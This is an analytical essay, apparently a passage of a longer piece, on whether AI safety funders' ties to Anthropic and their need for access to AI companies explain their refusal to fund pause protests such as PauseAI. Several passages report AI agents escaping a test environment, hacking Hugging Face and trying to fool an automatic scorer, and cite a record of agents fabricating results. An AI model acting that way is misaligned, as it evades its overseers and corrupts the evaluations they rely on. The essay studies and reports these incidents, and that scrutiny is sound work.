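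The Center lobbied but did not protest, so a funder who objects only to protests has no reason to avoid it. If groups that want binding limits on AI struggle to raise money even when they don't protest, the ties become a more plausible explanation. But ineffective groups also run out of money, so a lack of funding doesn't show that a group threatens the industry. Tallinn also complicates the theory, since he has the same kind of stake as Moskovitz but has funded groups that Moskovitz has not.

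The funding shortage is easier to establish than its cause. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) describes grassroots groups as "very underfunded" compared with other parts of AI safety. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, so the article is partly an insider's appeal for support. The shortage is equally consistent with funders protecting Anthropic and with funders thinking that marches don't work.

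Adam Scholl was the commenter who asked Karnofsky in April 2024 what he stood to lose from a pause. Under *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Scholl argued that the conflict of interest was more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. Karnofsky replied that selling the shares would make little difference, because he could not claim to be impartial about his wife's company either way. He also believed that almost everything he advocated would lower the shares' value, if it affected it at all.

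If Daniela Amodei owns an average founder's stake in Anthropic, it was worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A pause that halved the share price would reduce its value by $10 billion, although $8 billion of the loss would fall on charities if she keeps her pledge. The household would lose the other $2 billion, which is still a very large private stake in whether a pause happens. But Karnofsky says he favours a pause and was no longer doing much grantmaking, so the shares are better evidence of how large a conflict can be than of why Open Philanthropy turned anyone down.

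### The opposite charge

Other critics conclude from the same ties that the money is paying for too much alarm about AI. Politico made an early version of this case in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that spring to RAND, a research institute whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, joined Anthropic's trust in September.

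Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts with this funding would push for a licensing system that only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could cope with. Others worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI was already doing, such as bias and misinformation. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden those few companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had already opposed licensing, which he said "looks like picking winners".

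The charge later became popular among Donald Trump's allies. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires such as Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage the risks and realise the benefits of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made the better objection that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Sacks has also accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

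The most elaborate version came in September 2026 from Kevin Bass, an American blogger. Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz had put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where their value had risen from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that they now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Because Good Ventures pays for much of the AI safety field, Bass argued, a rise in Anthropic's value means more money for both journalism about the dangers of AI and organisations that evaluate AI models. The alarming coverage then strengthens the demand for evaluators and rules, and advertises the power of Anthropic's models. Bass concluded that all of these organisations needed Anthropic to survive.

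The thread reached an audience of nearly 6 million within days, according to 爱范儿's Chinese article about it, *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026). Later that month, a memo circulated in the White House in which a Trump political adviser called the links between the Amodeis and effective altruism "The Anthropic knot" (Curi and Caputo, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

Some of the critics' claims are careless. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* adds $5.9 billion that donors have already spent to $37.8 billion in pledges, so about 86 percent of its headline figure is money that donors have not handed over. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's account of the figures deceptive. Bass says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, although METR refuses money from the company.

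But Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spend money on AI policy. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, although it barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a political committee that favours regulation.

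If Bass is right that the shares went to Good Ventures, his claim also strengthens Elmore's case, because the foundation that would fund a protest grant now gets most of its wealth from a company the protesters want to stop. That would be a stronger tie than any Elmore has pointed to, though it began two years after her exchange with Open Philanthropy.

Both charges can be true, because a large company can gain from fear that leads to rules its rivals cannot afford, but lose from fear that leads to a ban. A funder that wanted to protect Anthropic might therefore pay for model testing, congressional fellows and policy research, but not for pickets. Open Philanthropy did roughly this. A funder with no ties that feared AI, trusted experts and thought a global treaty unrealistic would probably have done roughly the same, so the fact that the two charges are compatible adds little evidence for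 either.

Critics suspect METR of different biases. Bass thinks it has a stake in making AI look dangerous, while SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Both criticisms could be true, because an evaluator could overstate the general danger of AI and still go easy on one company.

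Other versions of the opposite charge do contradict Elmore's. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that people from the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's side, set up a fake grassroots group called Humans First. If Moskovitz's money were paying for a popular movement to halt AI, PauseAI US would have been an obvious group to fund. It was cheap, it already had volunteers, and its leader was publicly asking for donations. Coefficient Giving did not fund it, which counts against the idea that the funder wants a halt.

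Each charge also assumes something about what is good for Anthropic, which is less clear than the critics suggest. Raji thought licensing would entrench the company, Levine thought it would be a burden, and Clark opposed it. By September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for slower AI development, according to Curi and Caputo, and Amodei was proposing that companies commit to pacing their work. In 2023, a funder loyal to Anthropic had more reason to avoid talk of a slowdown than it has now, although a treaty that stopped the company altogether would still be a threat. If Coefficient Giving keeps refusing to fund even protests for the kind of slowdown Anthropic supports, loyalty to the company will become a weaker explanation.

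## The case that funders and grantees are protecting their access

A funder with no shares in Anthropic and no relatives on its staff could still have a private reason to avoid paying for a picket outside the company's offices. Many safety groups need access to things that only AI companies can grant and can withdraw at will, such as early models, internal data, meetings and jobs. If a company resents a protest and learns who paid for it, it can stop returning calls from the funder or from other groups the funder supports.

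Anthropic could cut off a funder's access in response to a march, even one that every legislator admired. This concern differs from the backlash argument, in which protest discredits moderate groups in the eyes of lawmakers. Wanting to protect access doesn't require any loyalty to Anthropic, since someone may think the company is dangerous and want to stay close to it for that reason.

### What a company can withdraw

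Early models and internal data are the hardest to replace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR couldn't get the same information elsewhere.

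Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against the people in charge of them, is in a similar position at OpenAI. It is placing six people inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Campaigners such as PauseAI have much less to lose, because they don't need anything from OpenAI to protest outside its offices.

Meetings matter to funders too. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, made its 2017 grant to OpenAI largely for the partnership, which is the best evidence that it valued closeness to a frontier company.

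A grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic one day has a reason not to recommend funding a protest there, even if their organisation has nothing to lose. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, and Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired away another colleague, Jacob Trefethen.

The risk to the funder is mostly indirect: its other grantees could lose their access to the company. For that to happen, the company would have to learn of the protest grant, blame the funder for it, and then retaliate against people who had nothing to do with the protest. That takes several steps, but the retaliation wouldn't require cancelling an agreement, because the company could just invite somebody else next time.

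### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

Redwood Research illustrates how much a grantee's access can matter to its funder. Coefficient Giving granted it $36,566,000 for research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to accept their training, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Eight months later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine what the agents had done.

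Redwood's part was smaller than this suggests. Two METR employees did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days the three spent on OpenAI's premises. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because of gaps in the data. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that they took no payment from OpenAI. Instead, OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity, with the agents' raw reasoning, and let them talk to staff.

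Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving's early bets on AI safety had "aged really well", and that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He also expected regulators to hire some of these people eventually. A funder that thinks this way wants the companies to keep inviting its grantees in. Berger denied that Coefficient Giving was "the Anthropic Foundation" and said he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if he is right, the access motive remains, because a funder that is neutral between the two companies may want good relations with both.

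Nobody has produced evidence that Coefficient Giving turned down a protest group to protect Redwood. Open Philanthropy also gave Elmore its answer about a pause in 2023, three years before OpenAI's invitation. It could already have been hoping for this sort of invitation, and the 2017 grant makes that believable, but such a motive is harder to document than a contract.

### What Elmore and Hendrycks report

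In July 2023 Elmore had just left Rethink Priorities to campaign for a pause. In a funding proposal posted on Manifund (2023), a site where donors choose projects to fund, she wrote that several people had told her they were afraid to do things the AI companies didn't like. They worried that the companies would stop cooperating with their own organisation or with the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR grew out of. Elmore asked how good an evaluation could be if its designers were trying not to annoy the companies.

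This is better evidence than her later claim that Open Philanthropy serves Anthropic's interests, because she was repeating what people said about their own motives, and wrote it down at the time, rather than inferring someone else's. It is still secondhand, from people she doesn't name, and appears in an appeal for money to do the opposite of what they were doing. She gives no example of a company cutting off anyone's access.

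Her tone was also much milder in 2023. She thought strategies that relied on the companies' cooperation were worth keeping, as long as someone else applied pressure from outside. On that view, a nervous evaluator does no harm by staying away from protests, but funders do harm if they rely on nervous evaluators for advice about whether anyone should protest.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gave more testimony in November 2026. The Center had organised an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and published it on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company has used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and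 lobbying for rules that suit it.

The letter does not demand a law, a treaty or a pause. It ends with a call to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Some of its content was especially awkward for Coefficient Giving's grantees. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), one of the Center's charges was that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Karnofsky led that revision, so a grantee who signed would have been criticising the work of its funder's co-founder.

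*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The leaders of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old AI safety group that wants development to stop, also signed. So did the heads of PauseAI and PauseAI US, who had fallen out earlier in the year.

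Hendrycks claimed that other groups privately backed the statement but feared for their relationships or future funding. He did not name them. The list of signatories is partly consistent with his claim. None of the roughly ninety people named on the statement's website gives METR, Redwood or Apollo as an affiliation, and those are among the groups with the most access to lose. But evaluators have a legitimate reason not to sign, because someone who has publicly called Anthropic reckless will have trouble persuading others that their next assessment of the company is impartial.

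People who dislike a letter's wording, or think the letter is unfair, often find it easier to tell the organiser privately that they agree but can't sign than to explain their objection. Hendrycks may have mistaken some polite refusals for support.

The two fears he mentioned also differ, because only the worry about relationships is about access. The worry about future funding is about money, and TNW points out that the next wave of money for scrutinising AI companies will come largely from shares in those companies. A group could have either worry without the other, and without names there is no way to find out which was more common.

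Hendrycks also has ties to AI companies. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography, says he has been a safety adviser to xAI since 2023, for a salary of $1 and no equity. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and a rival of Anthropic. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that in 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for companies that train AI models. Under his xAI terms, he stands to gain little money from the company's success, but he can attack Anthropic without endangering his relationship with xAI.

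His own organisation, the Center, has received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's side and still led the attack on Anthropic. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, signed about a month after Anthropic had said it was in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. So the prospect of access doesn't silence everyone, although Hugging Face has a business of its own and can afford to lose a contract that a small nonprofit could not.

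All of this concerns grantees. An open letter is milder than a protest, so a group that is afraid to sign one would presumably be more afraid of being linked to a protest, even through its funder. That would give the funder a reason to avoid paying for protests, but this is an inference, and neither Elmore nor Hendrycks has described a funder acting for that reason.

### When protecting access is justified

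A personal interest in keeping access is harder to judge than a financial interest in shares, because keeping access can serve the public as well as the person who has it. A researcher who gets access to OpenAI after a breach may learn something that makes another breach less likely, and may also enjoy the work and advance their career.

Losing access to an AI company can harm both AI safety and the funder or grantee itself. Let B be the benefit of a protest to AI safety, and let S be the loss to safety if the company withdraws access as a result, for instance because outsiders no longer find out about a dangerous model. Let P be the loss to the funder or grantee alone, such as a job offer that never comes. A funder that cares only about safety should pay for the protest if B is greater than S, but one that is also protecting itself will pay only if B is greater than S + P.

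Suppose B is 10, S is 12 and P is 4. The protest would do 10 units of good and 12 of harm, so the funder is right to refuse. Refusing would be right even if P were zero, so the funder's conflict of interest makes no difference.

If S is 8 and the other numbers stay the same, the protest would leave safety better off by 2, so the funder ought to pay. But if the funder also counts its own loss, P, the total loss is 12 and it refuses.

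More generally, P changes the outcome only when B lies between S and S + P. With S at 8 and P at 4, it matters only for protests worth between 8 and 12. The funder would refuse a protest worth 6 whatever its private interests were, and would pay for one worth 15 despite them. The access motive can therefore explain refusals when B was only moderately above S, but not why a funder would pass up a protest it thought was hugely valuable, unless P was enormous.

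Real funders can't estimate S nearly this well. The company might not retaliate at all, so S is the harm from losing access multiplied by the chance of losing it. If the harm is 32, a one-in-four chance makes S 8 and a three-in-eight chance makes it 12. Two sensible people could easily disagree by that much about how likely Anthropic is to cut off access over a picket, and one would fund the picket while the other refused.

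People who would personally lose from a break with the company will probably find the higher guess easier to believe. If so, P affects their decision by inflating their estimate of S. They can leave their own interests out of the calculation and still get the answer that suits them. This would be bias without bad faith, in the terms used earlier, because they would honestly deny that they refused in order to protect their careers.

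### How much access is worth to safety

When access allows better scrutiny, S is larger and a refusal is easier to defend. Some of that scrutiny has been good. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how investigators found that the agents could already produce answers for every task. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. Press reports had treated the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test. The investigators probably could not have worked out the agents' main aim without the transcripts.

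Evaluators have also published unflattering findings and kept their access. METR has compiled 44 cases of misbehaviour by the big developers' agents, some of which escaped from a test or made up their results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI still chose METR as one of four outside assessors in November 2026. A month earlier, in a long reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism more or less daily (the post appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). His reply is some evidence against a habit of retaliation, though any chief executive about to sell shares to the public would have good reason to write the same.

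If the companies tolerate criticism as well as this defence claims, a funder has less reason to think that a protest grant would harm its other grantees, and S shrinks because the chance of losing access is small. To avoid this, a defender has to say that companies treat protest differently from technical criticism, which may well be true. A list of incidents helps a company fix its product, while PauseAI wants it to stop making more advanced ones.

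When outside reviewers depend on a company's goodwill, the company can also limit what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Forlini traces the activity that led to the breach back to May, and OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. The question of why it took so long therefore fell mostly outside the review. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's own investigation was also out of scope. They say that OpenAI's redactions, apart from those they mention, removed nothing important to their conclusions.

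SE Gyges makes the general objection more harshly, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff know the company can throw them out if they "don't play nice". METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so SE Gyges doubts that METR could even keep a record of what the company is doing.

Evaluators seem to agree that goodwill isn't enough. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking for full editorial control, strong protection against company interference, and rules on payment. Later that month Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called the access available to outsiders insufficient, partly because companies had often let them test a model only shortly before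 its release.

Promises of more access have been kept unevenly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to admit evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the agreements OpenAI signed with its four assessors two months later fall short of that, but credits the company for acting without being forced to. Apollo accepted limits on what its team may see but insisted on the right to explain those limits in public, so readers of its reports will at least be able to tell where it couldn't look.

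Limits of this kind weaken the case for refusing to fund protest. If a company decides what evaluators see, losing access harms safety less than the evaluators might want to believe, so S falls. P doesn't fall with it, because a job at OpenAI is just as good for a career when access is limited. Poor access therefore makes it more likely that a refusal rests on private interest.

Elmore also argues in her 2023 proposal that outside pressure would strengthen the evaluators' bargaining position. If she is right, protest could increase access, and S might even be negative. Events since then give her some support. Anthropic announced METR's new access after signing a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and OpenAI presents its own agreements as fulfilling the same accord. But a company that gives way to a government that can pass laws may only be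 irritated by a hundred people with placards.

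## The funders' case that they refuse on the merits

Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Moskovitz do not seem to have publicly explained why they don't fund PauseAI, though Moskovitz has posted about AI on social media, where a remark about protest would be easy to miss. This section therefore draws their defence from what they and people close to them have said about refusals in general, their own investments and the AI companies. Critics have replied to most of these statements, often in the same comment threads.

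### What a refusal reveals

The most detailed defence comes from Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance work and had left Anthropic's board earlier in 2024. That November, in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), named after his Effective Altruism Forum username, he set out to correct misconceptions about what the funder supports and why. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, like most funders, turns down the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across, so a refusal "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". He added that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. By his account, staff often think a project is good but believe another funder would suit it better, or they have other priorities that quarter.

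He is nearly right about single refusals. Suppose an unbiased funder turns down 90 percent of applicants, while a funder that wants to protect Anthropic turns down every protest group. The second funder is only about 1.1 times as likely to refuse a given protest group (1 ÷ 0.9), so one refusal is very weak evidence of bias. Ten refusals in a row would be about 2.9 times as likely from the second funder (1 ÷ 0.9¹⁰), but only if the decisions were independent. In practice, the same few people would make all ten, with the same opinions.

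Muehlhauser added that some organisations are better off with other donors' money, such as one that wants funders without his employer's "past or present connections" to AI companies. A group that pickets Anthropic fits that description. His team advised more than 20 donors besides Good Ventures, and in the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them towards work on global catastrophic risks. A group that Good Ventures turned down might still get money through his team.

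Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought this made the other donors sound more important than they were. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser had said that the other donors decline most of what his team recommends. Muehlhauser disputed the estimate, especially for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the figure could be much lower for that team. A treaty campaign would most naturally have gone to Muehlhauser's team, so Habryka's objection is somewhat weaker in PauseAI's case. Muehlhauser did not say whether his team had ever recommended PauseAI to anyone.

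Another reader noticed that Muehlhauser had mentioned recommending conservative policy groups to "several funders" without naming Good Ventures. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures, the main donor, had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. His original post was accurate but did not mention this limit. Nothing he wrote rules out the possibility that Good Ventures set a similar limit on protest.

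Funders may also refuse because they are short of staff time. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". A later recruitment post by one of its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, emphasised a shortage of people instead. It describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years, and a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects for them. This shortage favours large grants. If PauseAI US takes as long to vet as Redwood Research did, a grantmaker can move about 120 times as much money in the same time by vetting Redwood. Even a grantmaker with no ties to Anthropic might well skip the smaller group for that reason.

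Another recruitment post, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, attributes the field's gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications. But Elmore has been asking for money in public since July 2023. PauseAI's own appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, says that a lack of money holds it back, and that in six months it ran a campaign across 12 national groups and held a conference at the European Parliament. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, so it doesn't usually depend on applications. Its staff almost certainly know about PauseAI, so if they refuse on the merits, they must think it less promising than the alternatives.

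### Quiet work and loud arguments

Muehlhauser gave a general reason that would count against PauseAI. His colleagues were unsure how large the danger from AI was, which dangers were worst and what could be done about them, so they spent most of their money on training people and basic research, and less on campaigns for any particular remedy. PauseAI campaigns for a particular remedy, a treaty to pause AI, so it would be a poor fit even for a funder with no ties to Anthropic. But there were exceptions to this tendency. Muehlhauser also said that some organisations the funder supports regularly advocate policies that nearly all frontier companies oppose. A critic can fairly ask why a pause was never among the exceptions.

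He came closer to the subject of protest in December 2024, speaking for himself. He wrote that his own view since 2010 had been that if anyone built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power. He was more agnostic once he took other people's opinions into account. He wanted those who expect catastrophe to argue "loudly and repeatedly", because he thought a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

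But he credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, export controls on chips and the companies' own scaling policies. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work. Its effect was limited while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had killed few people. This was a stronger reason for caution in 2024 than it is now that OpenAI's agents have escaped from a test and hacked another company.

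Habryka doubted that the quiet work had helped at all and guessed, without much confidence, that on balance it had done harm. He thought export controls were feeding an arms race between the United States and China, and that the companies' scaling policies had delayed rules that don't rely on the companies to supervise themselves. He also complained that people working out of sight often couldn't be honest about their motives. Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause lends some support to his complaint about scaling policies, but has little bearing on the safety institutes or the European code. If political will is missing, as both men thought, the quiet work can't get much further until somebody creates that will.

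Elmore faults the experts' forecasts. She recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that when she started organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. They accepted that the idea polled well but said the public didn't care much about the issue. About three years later, she sees it moving quickly into the mainstream. If the funders were listening to the same experts, they got poor advice. Her account also offers an innocent explanation of the answer she got from Open Philanthropy in 2023, because someone who believed a pause was impossible could have turned the idea down without having any tie to Anthropic.

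Another argument for the funders' priorities, raised in discussions of PauseAI, is that much safety research is useful whether or not AI development slows down, while a campaign for a pause is useful mainly if it makes a slowdown more likely. A funder who thinks a slowdown is unlikely will prefer the research. One critic replied that funders who dislike PauseAI could pay for a version they like better. But any group that campaigns has to choose its demands and tone, and those choices will put off some people who support a pause in general.

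### Grantees who criticise the companies

Muehlhauser also denied that his employer shielded the companies. He wrote that frontier companies were creating enormous risks and that their precautions were inadequate. He wanted people to celebrate whistleblowers, and thought the funder's grantees criticised the companies too rarely. Dickens, the private donor to PauseAI US, asked him for examples of grantees criticising companies in their official communications.

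In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted 32 links that a colleague had collected, calling them a "convenience sample" of criticism by Open Philanthropy staff and grantees. Twenty-nine were posts on X, six of them by the same researcher. The other three were a technical critique of Anthropic's research, an open letter about AI company employees' right to warn the public, and a Future of Life Institute report that graded AI companies on safety. Several grantees were among the graders.

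Habryka questioned two of the names. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, so its two journalists did not belong on the list. Muehlhauser admitted the mistake and offered a similar post by a grantee. The second person Habryka asked about worked at the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded in the past.

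The thirty remaining links show that a person can criticise an AI company in public and still have Open Philanthropy's money. They are a weaker answer to Dickens, who had asked about official communications, because most of them lead to posts by individuals. They also do little to rebut Elmore unless they criticise Anthropic, since a funder loyal to Anthropic would have no reason to mind attacks on OpenAI. The technical critique does concern Anthropic, but saying that the company's research has flaws is very different from asking a government to halt its main business. A funder happy to pay for such a critique might never pay for that kind of advocacy.

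### Loyalty to Anthropic

Some of the people with the closest ties to Anthropic have made statements that are hard to reconcile with the idea that they want it to win. Karnofsky has said that he would pause AI if it were up to him, and that his advocacy would if anything lower the value of his wife's shares. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he repeated an earlier statement that regulation should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves. One commenter told him that PauseAI was gaining momentum and asked him to push for a pause in his new job. Karnofsky answered other questions but apparently did not reply to this request.

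Karnofsky was more specific later, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin asked what would make Anthropic halt development. Speaking only for himself, he said that if a company wasn't sure whether its AI was dangerous, the big question was what it could achieve by pausing. He said that announcing a pause might shock governments into regulating or persuade rivals to stop, or people might laugh at the company and carry on with the race.

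Someone can therefore want a pause but not want to fund a campaign for one, because he may expect it to fail. PauseAI's supporters can reply that whether people would laugh depends on what they already believe about AI, and that changing those beliefs is most of what PauseAI does. His opinions are also only indirect evidence about the grants, because he was mostly no longer making them.

Berger said in September 2026, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," just after Smith had mentioned the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. A funder could be neutral between the two companies and still not want anyone to stop them both. Berger also said that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", which is a reason to fund outside scrutiny, but not necessarily protests.

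TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) raises a problem that would remain even if Berger were completely impartial. Once scrutiny of AI companies depends on money from their shares, a fall in the share price would cut the budget for that scrutiny just as the need for it grew. But most of the money Coefficient Giving has given away so far came from Facebook, which makes Berger's denial more convincing for past refusals than for later ones.

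Moskovitz went further than either of them on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times in the report that Jacobine reposted. He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier company should slow down and stop racing. This is the best evidence against Elmore's claim that the funder wants Anthropic to win, because it is hard to see why someone trying to help the company would say this on its first day of trading.

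The protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day wanted something similar. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI on their own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety, spoke at the protest. Moskovitz did not mention the protesters in the remarks the New York Times quoted. Asking companies to slow down is milder than asking for a ban, and it costs less than making a grant. His statement came three years after Elmore's exchange with Open Philanthropy, so it is better evidence of what he thinks now than of what anyone there thought in 2023.

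An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which it would push competitors to be careful too by showing that a careful company could succeed. A donor who believed this would see little point in picketing Anthropic, and Moskovitz may well have believed it in 2021. His call for Anthropic to stop racing suggests that he has become less sure.

### Tallinn's reasons for investing

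Tallinn has defended his investments at more length than Moskovitz has. In an online discussion of Anthropic's early backers, he described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known AI founders can raise money easily, so they would get it from somebody else if he refused. He also thinks his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares are likely to rise and leave him with more to give.

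That works a bit like insurance. Suppose a donor holds $100 million in AI shares, which would double in value if AI advanced rapidly and halve if governments imposed a pause. The donor would have $200 million to spend in the more dangerous case and $50 million in the safer one. Someone who really reasons this way has no reason to oppose a pause, because they would have less need for the money it cost them.

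The insurance fails if the shares fall and the danger remains. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely frontier companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed. Such a fall would shrink the $100 million to $20 million, perhaps because of a market panic that did nothing to reduce the danger. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because funding could be worth less then. Tallinn himself admits that he can't easily turn his shares into cash, so the insurance doesn't work well if very powerful AI is close.

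Tallinn rejects the idea that AI would not have happened without him, but he accepts that the criticism is fair if one judges the policy of investing instead of his single investment. One investor's refusal changes very little, but it might change something if everyone who reasons as he does refused. Tallinn thought that Anthropic would have raised just as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms, though he found it plausible that having investors who cared about safety had helped it recruit its first staff.

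Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and worried that he would become biased in its favour, both in what he thought and in what he said. Tallinn replied that he had also hesitated over what investing would signal. He agreed with another critic that investing in a company can make it socially harder to speak out against it later. The same critic complained that Tallinn's published grant priorities put almost no pressure on AI companies, and suggested paying for local campaigns against data centres. Tallinn answered that the priorities badly needed an update and that he had forwarded the criticism to the people drafting it. His answer was friendlier than one would expect from someone protecting his shares, but he didn't commit to any specific change.

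Tallinn said in passing that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute follow roughly the same policy. If he is right about the Institute, it has both invested in AI and given PauseAI US$200,000. That would make it hard to argue that owning AI shares is enough to stop a funder from paying for protest.

### Colleagues and status

When Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, readers objected to the shares he would receive. An Anthropic employee replied that they owned shares too, but thought these accounted for a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgment. They said they were influenced more by the opinions of the people around them, having a secure, high-status job, being afraid to say something wrong or hurtful, and being in the know. They didn't notice themselves thinking about their shares when they argued inside the company for something that would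 cost it money. Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that sways them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to suspect this.

If the employee is right, critics who focus on Moskovitz's shares have picked the wrong conflict of interest, and it matters less that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit. But the structural argument gets stronger, because it no longer depends on anyone owning shares. A grantmaker who owns none can still have friends at Anthropic, respect its researchers and hope to work there one day. On the employee's account, Muehlhauser's board seat endangered his judgment more than shares would have, because it meant regular meetings with the people who ran Anthropic.

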